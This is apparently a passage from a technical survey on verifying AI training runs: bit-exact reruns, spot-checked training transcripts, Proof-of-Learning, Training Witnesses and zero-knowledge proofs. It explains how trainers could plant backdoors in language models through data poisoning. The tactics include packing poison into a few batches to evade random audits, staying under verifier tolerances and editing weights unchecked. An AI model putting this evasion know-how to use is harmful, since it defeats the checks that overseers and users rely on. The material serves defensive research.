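Rhyner and colleagues used this method to train a model with eight billion weights for 200 steps and got bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. On the AMD GPUs, the results also stayed the same when they divided the work among the GPUs differently. At the larger input sizes they tested, steps took 12% to 61% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training.

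### Settling a dispute with one honest party

With exact arithmetic, it takes very little computing power to find out who is lying. In Verde, a client gives the same training job to several companies. If they return different models, a referee, who may be the client, decides which is right. The referee is certain to accept the correct result if at least one company is honest, even if all the others collude.

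Suppose Alder and a university both ran the declared training and got different weights, and Brook is the referee.

1. Both send Brook the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. Brook finds the first that differs.
2. Both repeat the stretch just before it and send hashes of 20 checkpoints within that stretch. They continue until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step. Altogether each repeats less than 6% of the run.
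3. Both then list the operations in that step, with hashes of the numbers that went into and came out of each one. Brook finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If they disagree about what went in, Brook checks the hashes to see where those numbers came from. If they disagree only about what came out, Brook computes that one operation itself.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the last step needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Most of the computation is in the training, which at least two parties have to do in full. If every party is dishonest, Brook will still accept one of the false results. Two companies that rent the same data centre, or use the same tampered software, may return the same wrong weights without conspiring.

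### Comparing trainers without an exact match

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) tried to detect backdoors without requiring identical arithmetic. The client divides the training into stretches, sends some of them to several cloud providers at once, and measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. Honest providers should return models that behave similarly, while a provider that is also training in a backdoor should return one that behaves differently. The client looks for the tightest cluster of distances and runs a statistical test to see whether its main provider belongs to it.

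In the main experiment, with a small image classifier, eight of the sixteen servers were honest and each of the other eight planted a different backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious servers. It also caught two known attacks on language tasks. But it assumes that the malicious companies don't cooperate or use the same backdoor, because two identically backdoored models would look as similar as two honest ones. Using n companies for the whole run takes n times as much computation as training once, and checking only some stretches of the run leaves the rest unchecked.

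Unlike an exact-match check, a method that tolerates differences has to set a limit on them, and an attacker can aim to stay just under that limit. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed such an attack and got past Jia and colleagues' method in at least one setting. Their own method compares the gradients computed in each step instead of the finished models, and sets its tolerance from honest runs on ten GPUs. It stopped every attack they tried, but they say it aims to detect only deviations that exceed the tolerance.

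### Exact training on large clusters

Large developers want repeatable training for debugging, since a fault that doesn't recur is hard to find. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for all stages of training and running a frontier model, with what its developers call minimal overhead. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is becoming standard in industry, although it can slow attention, one of a language model's main operations, by up to 37.9%. A better schedule for the additions made the slowest part up to 1.28 times as fast. Rhyner and colleagues list only 2% overhead for Megatron Core, a widely used training library, but it guarantees identical results only for repeated runs with the same configuration. Alder could use such software to repeat its own run, but a verifier would have to obtain the same machines.

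Fine-tuning is easier to repeat because it is short. *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit.

The most complete example for a base model is OPEN-1B, which the computing company Gensyn released in September 2026. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for 27.8 days (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). A newer version of RepOps fixed the order of additions within and between GPUs, and the data order didn't depend on how many machines took part. Anyone can therefore repeat a step of the cluster's work on a single NVIDIA GPU, ordinary processor or Apple computer by computing the 48 GPUs' shares one after another.

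Gensyn published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. The run crashed or stopped several times, and the developers used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps gave the same results as before. They used 42 as the seed, a common choice among programmers, rather than drawing one in public.

All this made training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with optimised PyTorch. The overheads reported for RepOps in 2025 are much lower, partly because both sides of that comparison used slow 32-bit arithmetic. OPEN-1B also scores worse on standard tests than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, averaging 25.4 against 31.9. Most of that gap may come from the training text, since OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as much.

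### Which released models anyone could rerun

A rerun requires the exact data in their original order, the code, the settings, the seed and a description of the software and hardware. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition requires enough information about the data to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but not the exact data. Hatta observes that equivalent data won't give identical weights.

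| Release | What the developer published | What a rerun could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeepSeek and most other open-weight models | weights and part of the method | nothing comparable |
| OLMo, Apertus, Marin, Pythia | weights, data and recipe | a similar model |
| OPEN-1B | the same, plus step hashes and replay software | the same weights, bit for bit |

A repeated run that produces only a similar model is still some help. If somebody repeated Pythia's training and got a model that behaved very differently, the published description would clearly be wrong. But a backdoor changes so little of a model's ordinary behaviour that it could easily go unnoticed among the innocent differences between runs. The documentation also has to be accurate. Anyone who had followed the PolyPythia documentation would have started three models from the wrong initial weights.

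A developer can't make a training run exactly repeatable after it has finished. If the run did its additions in whatever order the GPUs finished, and nobody recorded that order, even the developer can't reproduce the weights exactly.

Based on OPEN-1B's figures, one rerun takes 48 GPUs running for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. The cost estimates in the table assume that a GPU-hour rents for $3 and that cost is proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

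| Model | Ordinary software | Bit-exact software, as for OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B, 400 billion tokens | 4,700 GPU-hours, $14,000 | 32,000 GPU-hours, $96,000 |
| Alder's model, 140 billion tokens | 7,100 GPU-hours, $21,000 | 49,000 GPU-hours, $150,000 |
| A model of OPEN-1B's size, 4 trillion tokens (as for OLMo 2 1B) | 47,000 GPU-hours, $140,000 | 320,000 GPU-hours, $960,000 |

A university consortium or a large insurer could afford the first two rows. For the largest models, Hatta thinks it is unrealistic to demand full reproducibility from most organisations at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and shared testing services. Donaghy and colleagues instead expect many volunteers to check single steps of OPEN-1B, because repeating the whole run on one GPU would take years.

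### When both runs use the same tampered software

Matching hashes are weaker evidence against tampering if both runs used the same compromised tools. For example, if somebody altered the compiler that built Alder's training software, the software could adjust the weights to add a backdoor whenever it detects a language model. A university that repeats the run with a copy of that software would get the same backdoor and the same hash.

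*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack in which the attacker adds two pieces of code to a compiler's source. One recognises the program that checks users' passwords and inserts a secret way in. The other recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both pieces again. The attacker compiles the altered source once, then deletes the additions. The source is then clean, but every compiler built from it using the infected compiler is also infected. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts that Thompson did this to another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. Thompson's paper suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

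Wheeler's remedy uses a second compiler, an idea Henry Spencer first posted in 1998. Here, A is the suspect compiler, s is its source code, and T is an unrelated compiler. The notation c(s, X) means the program that results from compiling s with X.

1. Compile s with A and check that this reproduces A. If it doesn't, something other than the source affects the result, and the test can't continue.
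2. Compile s with T. The result, c(s, T), consists of different machine instructions from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as the source describes.
3. Compile s again, this time with c(s, T). If A is honest, the two behave identically, so the result should match A bit for bit:

c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

If A contains hidden code, the result will differ, because A wasn't used in the last two steps. T can contain hidden code too, as long as that code wouldn't affect this particular source in the same way. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the much larger GCC as T.

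The same reasoning applies to training, but the check is simpler. Wheeler needs to compile twice because two untampered compilers turn the same source into different instructions. Two untampered training programs that follow the same arithmetic should produce the same weights, so a single rerun with unrelated software and hardware is enough. Wheeler also recommends using tools older than the program under test. A compiler archived before Alder designed its model is unlikely to contain code that targets that model.

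Unrelated training software is hard to find, however. Repeating OPEN-1B's steps on both NVIDIA and Apple chips would expose tampering in one manufacturer's tools. But every replay uses RepOps, which is proprietary, so malicious code in that library could affect the original run and all the replays. An independent replacement would have to add numbers in exactly the same order as RepOps to match its results. CertiSum's approach is more promising because an exact sum, rounded once, has only one correct value. Two teams could write separate programs and get the same bits, as long as they also agreed on how to round functions such as exponentials.

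Wheeler notes that a match shows only that the compiled program corresponds to its source. The source may still be malicious, so someone has to read it. For a model, that includes reading the training data.

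## Spot-checking a recorded training run

A verifier who can't afford to repeat Alder's whole run can repeat a random part of it. For this, Alder has to keep a training transcript, a committed record of the data, states and steps of the run. The basic design has four steps:

1. As training proceeds, Alder hashes the batch, the weights and the optimiser state at every step and enters the hashes in a public log.
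2. Once the record is complete, a random number that Alder could not have predicted, such as a beacon output, selects the steps to check.
3. Alder hands over the stored state and the batch for each selected step. The verifier compares them with the logged hashes, so Alder can't substitute others.
4. The verifier replays the step and compares the result with the state that Alder recorded next.

The steps to check have to be selected after the training run is recorded. If Alder knew the selection in advance, it could run those steps honestly and do whatever it liked in the others.

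### The chance of catching a false step

A step is false if its recorded result doesn't follow from the recorded starting state, batch and code. Each recorded state is the result of one step and the start of the next. So if the final weights differ from what honest training would give, the trainer must have recorded at least one false step.

Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and a replay always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. A single failed replay discredits the transcript, so the chance of catching the trainer is

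1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False steps (k) | 1% of steps replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of false steps an attacker needs depends on the attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which describes the planted-document experiment mentioned at the start, offers some guidance. In that experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If Alder mixed one such document into each of 250 steps, a verifier replaying 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of noticing.

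Saved states take up so much storage that this check is harder in practice. At two million tokens per step, Alder's 140 billion tokens take 70,000 steps. If each weight and its optimiser state take 12 bytes together, one saved state takes up 84 gigabytes, and all 70,000 take up 5.9 petabytes. Alder would probably save a state only every thousand steps, which would take 5.9 terabytes. But the verifier would then have to replay a thousand steps to check one segment, and k would be the number of false segments instead of false steps. If Alder put all 250 documents into one segment, a verifier who replayed 1% of the segments would have a 1% chance of catching it.

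### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 under the name Proof-of-Learning. They wanted to settle ownership disputes. A developer shows that a model is its own by producing the checkpoints that led to it, and a verifier replays the training between a few of them. Different chips round differently, so the verifier accepts small discrepancies. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, a segment passes if, nearly always,

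|Ŵ − W| / (average distance moved) < δ,

where W is the recorded checkpoint at the end of the segment, Ŵ is the verifier's own result, and the denominator averages how far the two lie from the checkpoint before. The original scheme only had to defeat cheats who spent less computing power than the real training had taken.

Other researchers soon forged such proofs by constructing data that moved the weights from one chosen checkpoint to the next during a replay, so a false history passed the check. A forger could also start from supposedly random weights that were already close to the finished model's, or falsify a modest share of the checkpoints and rely on the verifier replaying only a few.

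In 2023, Choi and colleagues repaired the scheme and extended it to a harder problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, in which the trainer has to show exactly which data produced the weights. Their data-derived seed, described earlier, blocks the first two forgeries. To detect invented checkpoints, they needed a test that took little enough compute to run on every checkpoint.

### What a model remembers of its recent data

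Their test relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just read. For a document d and weights W, they measure

M(d, W) = average error on unused text − error on d.

For text from a given segment, M is highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then gradually declines. An invented checkpoint, or one made by averaging two real ones, doesn't show this pattern. Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with up to a billion weights, although it seems to weaken near the end of training. Testing a 1% sample of the text takes about 1.3% as much computing power as training.

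The test also catches a trainer who skips some of the declared data, because the model won't have memorised the missing documents. It can't detect added data, because the verifier can measure M only for documents it knows about. When the researchers secretly added 50% more text to a segment, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. The addition was detected only because the weights had moved further than expected.

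A backdoor needs far less text than that. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of one GPT-2 segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect backdoors inserted through such small additions.

Traces of the training order survive in the finished weights too. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use them to test whether one model descends from another. They rank a sample of training passages by how probable the suspect model finds them, rank the same passages by when the original model read them, and compute the correlation ρ between the two rankings. If the original developer shuffled its data and the suspect model is unrelated, ρ should be close to zero. For n passages, the test statistic is roughly

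t ≈ ρ√n.

The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but n can be large. With ρ = 0.01 and a million passages, t is 10, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in 10²² tests. The test was run on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

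This could help to check a developer's account of an existing model. For example, the researchers' results strongly suggest that pythia-2.8b-deduped, which many researchers use to study training, was trained on the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its documentation. A developer that doesn't want to publish all its data could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. But a match only confirms that the model went through the declared run. It doesn't rule out extra training documents, because a few hundred would hardly affect the correlation.

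### Replaying only the last layers

Memorisation tests miss added data, so verifiers still need to replay training steps. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replay method that takes less computation, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. An auditor checks a step as soon as the trainer has finished it. The auditor starts from the same weights and runs the declared batch through the whole model, but updates only the final layer or the last few layers. This avoids working backwards through all the earlier layers, which takes the most computation in training, and makes the check up to three times as fast as the original step.

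The method was tested by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In three of them, checking the final layer was enough to detect the attack when 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, the final layer alone showed a clear change only at 50%, though checking a few more layers helped. The method needs identical hardware on both sides, and it becomes less accurate if the auditor waits several steps before checking.

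The method is suited to catching an employee who swaps the training data, but not one who changes the weights directly. The auditor never compares the earlier layers, so a trainer could edit those weights by hand after a step, and the next check would start from the edited version. The experiments don't cover this case.

### Random audits with a tolerance

OVIG, Su and colleagues' method for comparing gradients while allowing for differences between GPUs, is also a spot-check. The trainer saves its state only at the end of each stretch of steps and commits to all the saved states after training. A committee then replays a random selection of the stretches. Su and colleagues estimated the added computation and the storage needed for fine-tuning a small part of a Qwen model for a million steps, in stretches of 2,000 steps. A committee of five that replays 25 of the 500 stretches would add 14.3%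 to the total computation. Saving the state once per stretch instead of at every step would reduce storage from 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes.

The choice of what to compare turned out to matter a great deal. In their strongest attack, the trainer adds a second gradient that pushes the model towards a wrong answer:

g_attack = g_normal + λ · g_target.

The attack makes λ as large as the check allows. With no check, it changed 86% of the targeted answers in the Qwen model, and it did equally well against the memorisation test. Measuring the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, stopped the attack when the verifier compared single steps, but the attack succeeded every time over stretches of 2,000 steps. OVIG stopped it in both cases. OVIG's tolerance wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps under fixed settings, and at most 1.1% of honest stretches when the tolerance was reused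 from another dataset.

None of this helps if the committee doesn't replay the stretch that contains the attack. A trainer who tampers with one stretch in 500 has a 95% chance of escaping a 5% audit. Su and colleagues therefore make the trainer pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails. Ignoring the trainer's fee and any computing costs it saves by cheating, cheating doesn't pay if

deposit > V · (1 − P) / (P − f),

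where V is what the successful fraud is worth to the trainer, P is the chance of detection and f is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest run. With P = 5% and f = 0.5%, the deposit has to be about 21 times V. If a backdoor in Alder's model were worth a million dollars to Alder, the deposit would have to be $21 million. This works for a company that cheats to save computing costs, but a backdoor in a popular base model could be worth far more, and an intelligence agency might not care about the deposit. The committee also needs an honest majority.

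### Training Witnesses

The most complete system of this kind so far appeared in September 2026. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, aim to let researchers prove what they trained a model on, without anyone having to repeat the training. A program called the prover runs alongside the training and writes a certificate as it goes. For each step it does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state before the step, and a hash of the batch.
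2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It hashes these records together with the earlier ones and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared update again from the saved state. It compares the fingerprint of the weights and the complete optimiser state, and records the value of one randomly chosen weight from each version.

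Whether a step is checked depends on a result that the trainer has already committed to, so the trainer can't cheat only on unchecked steps. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace a record without breaking the chain. The trainer signs each record with a single-use key and derives the next key from a hash of the old one, so someone who obtained the current key could not use it to rewrite earlier records.

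The declared update is a compiled program. The prover measures its size, and the certificate includes its hash. If the program's size were not limited, a trainer could hide undeclared training data inside it.

#### How the weight fingerprints work

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the prover first compresses each weight matrix W by multiplying it by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns:

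sketch = W · Q.

It then hashes the sketch. For example, if a row has three weights, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and Q adds them up, the sketch is 0.6. Changing any single weight changes the sum, but a trainer can raise one weight by 0.1 and lower another by 0.1 without changing it. With a random Q of l columns, any change that preserves the sketch has to alter at least l + 1 weights in the row. If Q reduces rows of 4,096 weights to 41 numbers, the trainer has to alter at least 42 weights in every row it changes.

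This ensures that the sketch detects tiny edits. Larger edits change more weights, so the random check in step 4 is more likely to hit one. Anyone with the finished model can compute the same sketch and check whether the certificate is for that model.

The batches get a second kind of hash that covers every short window of tokens. A verifier can use it to check whether a particular passage was in the training data. Confirming that a passage was absent is useful for showing that a developer didn't train on the test questions.

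#### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma ran the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, replaying 1% of steps. For the largest model, which they trained on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The certificate grows with the length of training, but a verifier can check it as it arrives, without storing it or running any training.

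They also swapped, added and removed training sequences. The system caught almost all changes large enough, by Souly's figures, to plant a backdoor, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. In another test, they tried to train a model with 100 million weights to change its answers on chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same, but they couldn't do it without noticeably damaging the model's ordinary behaviour.

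The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. Suppose an attacker finds a change to the weights that the sketch doesn't register. A replay can then expose it only through the randomly chosen weight, so the chance of detection at that step is at least

p · (number of altered weights / number of weights).

If Alder altered 0.02% of its weights in this way, that minimum would be 0.01 × 0.0002, or one in 500,000. Training on poisoned data is riskier for the trainer because it normally also changes the optimiser state, which the replay compares in full, so the ordinary 1% applies. The weak guarantee matters mainly for direct edits to the weights, and the evidence of protection against those comes from experiments on a small model.

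#### What the system takes for granted

The verifier needs the complete initial state, and the certificate doesn't show whether that state was clean. If Alder trains from scratch, a verifier can recompute the initial weights from a publicly drawn seed. But if Brook fine-tunes Alder's finished model and publishes a certificate, it covers only Brook's training, so a backdoor already in Alder's weights can remain in Brook's model undetected.

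The other large assumption is that the trainer can't subvert the prover, which runs and replays the training on the trainer's own computer. If the trainer could extract the prover's signing keys, it could sign any training history. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the prover ran correctly. The practical version uses an obfuscated program instead, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code elsewhere or modify it unnoticed. They had an AI coding agent attack it for eight hours, without success, but they describe this as a minimal exercise and not a professional security audit. The obfuscated program may be secure enough for a research leaderboard, where the reward for cheating is small, but it offers little protection against a hostile developer with months to study it.

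Each run also gets only one attempt, and a run that the trainer abandons counts as rejected. Liu and Sharma add that retrying would be impractical because, at a 1% replay rate, a cheating trainer would need about a hundred full training runs to pass the checks once. By the formula above, that figure holds for a trainer who falsifies about 459 steps, but one who falsifies only five would pass on the first attempt 95% of the time.

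### Poison packed into a few steps

An attacker may need to falsify no more than five training steps. Souly and colleagues took three checkpoints of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, from early, middle and late in its training, and continued training each on batches of 1,024 sequences that were all poisoned. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. After four batches it did so reliably, regardless of how much clean text the model had already been trained on.

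| How the trainer spreads the poison | False steps | Chance of detection at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 documents in separate steps | 500 | 99.3% |
| 250 documents in separate steps | 250 | 92% |
| Five fully poisoned batches | 5 | 4.9% |
| Four fully poisoned batches | 4 | 3.9% |

Packing poison into a few batches takes more of it in total. Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, against 250 documents in the main experiment, though the two experiments planted different behaviours. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of consecutive updates to learn a backdoor, so packing the poison into fewer steps would waste some of it. But a trainer can produce as many poisoned sequences as it wants. An outsider who plants web pages can't pack them, because the trainer decides the order of the data. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection, but they spread their attacks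 evenly over the run, so their result doesn't cover packing.

A single training step may be enough to plant a crude backdoor. When Seddik and colleagues poisoned a quarter of one fine-tuning batch, their four models then refused 69% to 88% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. They also refused about 15% to 46% of harmless requests without it, which users would soon notice.

Later training can weaken or remove a backdoor. Souly's team added five poisoned batches near the end of a run, and further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, although about a thousand clean steps did not remove it. The poisoned model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. In the team's separate experiments, backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The team cautions that these models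 were small and that Anthropic's earlier work found backdoors surviving in larger ones. An attacker inside Alder would do best to poison the last steps of the last stage, which a transcript of only the main training run would not cover.

Replaying more steps at random is an expensive remedy. To catch four false steps with 99% probability, a verifier would have to replay 68% of the run, since 1 − 0.01^(1/4) ≈ 0.68. There are cheaper options:

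- **Replaying the end in full.** The last thousand of Alder's 70,000 steps make up 1.4% of the run. Checking all of them would force an attacker to act earlier and accept that the backdoor may fade.
- **Choosing suspicious steps.** Choi and colleagues already replay segments in which the weights moved unusually far, and four fully poisoned batches might well stand out. But they point out that a trainer could secretly lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each move, to make the jump smaller.
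- **Sharing the work.** If m people each replay a different random 1% of the steps, they catch a single false step with probability 1 − 0.99^m. For 99% certainty, 459 people would be enough. OPEN-1B's published hashes and checkpoints already allow this. Training Witnesses makes its checks during the run, so outsiders can't add more afterwards unless the trainer has kept the states.

### Poison in the declared data

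If the poisoned documents are in the data that Alder declares, there are no false steps (k = 0), so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)⁰ = 0, even if the verifier replays the entire run. This case gets worse as models grow, because developers collect more text while an attacker still needs only about 250 documents, according to Souly's result.

Somebody therefore has to examine the data itself. This is worthwhile because the transcript ties the model to one set of documents, so a trainer can't show auditors a clean dataset and train on another without recording false steps. The auditors need the text as well as the hashes, and they should get it before training begins. Alder could commit to its data, give auditors a month to search it, remove anything they find, commit again, and only then draw the seed.

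Reading documents at random would be unlikely to turn up a poisoned one. At 1,680 tokens each, Alder's 140 billion tokens would make about 83 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents would be one in 333,000. An auditor who read 10,000 documents would have a 3% chance of coming across a poisoned one, and might not recognise it.

Auditors can narrow the search by setting aside text that others have already examined. Liu and Sharma built a public leaderboard that compares the hashes in a certificate with those of known text collections and shows how much of the training data came from each. But a well-known collection isn't necessarily clean. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, the dataset behind the OLMo models. That is more than a thousand times the share of poisoned text in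 the training data of their largest model. Auditors would need to know when and where the developer collected each document to look for pages edited shortly beforehand.

Auditors can also use the training data to build a list of possible triggers, which scanners of finished models lack. Hughes and colleagues could pick out a planted trigger by trying candidates one at a time, but they had put it on the list themselves. Auditors could collect unusual phrases that occur in a few hundred documents and are followed by similar content, then try each phrase on the finished model. They would have many to try, because real text is full of names, codes and copied fragments that look as odd as a trigger.

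This approach would probably have found the backdoors in Souly's experiments, which all used a fixed phrase as the trigger. It would not find a trigger that is a topic or a writing style. Souly and colleagues also mention that other researchers taught a model a response to a secret prompt without including that response in its training data, so even a perfect search of the text for the response would have found nothing.

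## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware for training

Repeating a training run or spot-checking it usually means showing someone the training data. Alder may not be allowed to do that, for instance if the data includes medical records or text licensed under a confidentiality agreement. Training Witnesses can keep data private, but it relies on an obfuscated program running on Alder's computer. Alder could instead publish a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, or train on secure hardware, which signs a statement about the program it ran.

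### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

Suppose Alder has published a commitment to its dataset. It claims to know a dataset that matches the commitment and that gives the published weights when the declared program trains on it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the properties that a proof needs. For Alder's claim they amount to this:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and Alder follows the protocol, an honest verifier accepts the proof.
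- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no efficient cheat can make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who doesn't know the data could write a fake transcript that no efficient observer can tell from a real one. Since the transcript could have been written without the data, it can't reveal anything about the data. This doesn't contradict soundness, because the faker is allowed to choose the verifier's random questions in advance, which Alder can't do.

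Many of these proofs are also succinct, meaning they stay short and quick to check even when the computation was long. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is built into the public proof or the program that checks it.

### Turning a training step into equations

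Proof systems calculate in a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a large prime. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplies every number in the network by 2¹⁶ and rounds it to a whole number, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Each operation in a training step then becomes an equation between whole numbers.

Take a model with a single weight w = 5, an input x = 2, a target y = 6 and a learning rate of 1/4. One training step gives these equations, where w′ is the new weight:

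z = w · x, or 10 = 5 × 2 (the prediction)

e = z − y, or 4 = 10 − 6 (the error)

g = e · x, or 8 = 4 × 2 (the slope)

4 · (w − w′) = g, or 4 × (5 − 3) = 8 (the update).

Alder commits to all these values and proves, without revealing them, that they satisfy the equations. If it claimed a new weight of 7, the last equation would become −8 = 8.

A real step has billions of equations, so the verifier combines them. Write E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on for the left side of each equation minus the right side, which should all be zero. After Alder has committed to its values, the verifier picks a random number r and checks that

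E₁ + r·E₂ + r²·E₃ + … = 0.

For k equations, if any E is not zero, at most k − 1 values of r can satisfy this check. zkDL's prime has about 255 bits, so a million equations containing an error would pass with a probability below one in 10⁷⁰. In practice, Alder can compute r by hashing its commitments instead of exchanging messages with the verifier.

The sumcheck protocol is a shortcut for checking matrix products. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each entry of the product is a sum of 4,096 (2¹²) terms. The protocol takes 12 rounds to reduce the claim about that sum to a claim about a single random point. In each round, the prover sends a simple polynomial and the verifier sends a random number.

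ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is harder because it isn't made of additions and multiplications. Sun and colleagues have the prover supply the binary digits of z, including a sign digit b that is 1 if z is negative. The equation b · (b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1, and the output is (1 − b) · z. The same digit determines whether the slope passes back through the unit. For more complicated functions such as exponentials, other systems use a public table of correct input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

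### Joining the steps

Alder commits to the weights after each step and starts the next step from that commitment, so it can't switch weights in between. Every step has a proof, whereas a spot-check usually misses a single false step.

Sun and colleagues prove many training steps at once. The prover commits to the inputs and outputs of every ReLU, so the proof doesn't have to follow the order of training. The prover can stack similar operations from different layers and steps and prove them together.

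*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) instead uses recursion in its system, Kaizen. The proof for step t establishes that step t was correct and that the prover had a valid proof for step t − 1. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run, and its size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

### What the proofs cost

| System | Training proved | Prover time per step | Proof size | Verifier time |
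|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | simple image classifier, 10 million weights, 64 images per step | 0.86 seconds | 8.7 kB per step | 0.19 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | image classifier (VGG-11), 10 million weights, 16 images per step | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB for the run | 0.13 seconds for the run |

The zkDL figures are for 1,024 steps stacked together on one A100 GPU. zkDL's widely quoted speed of under a second per step depends on stacking at least 16 steps. Proving each step separately took 6.2 seconds, and following the original order of the computation took 49 seconds. A verifier would need 3.7 hours to check 70,000 steps. Kaizen takes far longer to produce a proof, but anyone can check it almost instantly.

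For language models, researchers have concentrated on LoRA fine-tuning, where the original weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that a verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the size of that system's model as not reported, which makes the speed hard to judge. It also reports that another system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

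At these speeds, Brook could prove a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps in 5 to 9 hours with Akgül and colleagues' system, or in 34 to 69 hours with VeriLoRA. Those times may be acceptable for a model that handles insurance claims. But Akgül and colleagues' proof allows small deviations because it replaces some functions with approximations. Su and colleagues' attack on earlier checks showed that a trainer can exploit such a tolerance, so the limits on these deviations need testing against a deliberate attacker.

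Xia and colleagues explain that proving takes so long because GPUs are built to multiply short, low-precision numbers, while many proof systems need exact multiplication of 256-bit numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with seven billion weights, it allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it can run on one GPU only because it processes the layers one at a time.

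### From ten million weights to a base model

By a rough calculation, this is far from enough to prove the training of Alder's model. The calculation assumes that proving time is proportional to the number of weights times the number of training examples, with each token counted as one example. zkDL handles 10 million × 64 = 640 million weight-examples in 0.86 seconds, while Alder's run has 7 billion × 140 billion, or about 10²¹. The table compares the resulting estimate with ordinary training, at the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier.

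| Basis of the estimate | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7,100 | $21,000 |
| Proof at 1,000 times the cost of training (VeriLoRA) | 7.1 million | $21 million |
| Proof at zkDL's measured speed | 370 million | $1.1 billion |

Both proof estimates are probably too low, because VeriLoRA doesn't have to prove updates to the original weights and zkDL's network has no attention layers. Kaizen's speed would give a figure about 4,000 times higher than zkDL's, but the comparison is unfair to Kaizen because its network uses each weight many times per image. For a larger model, even if proving cost only 1,000 times as much as training, the proof for a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. Liu and Sharma conclude that such proofs are usually too slow to be practical, which is correct for base models today.

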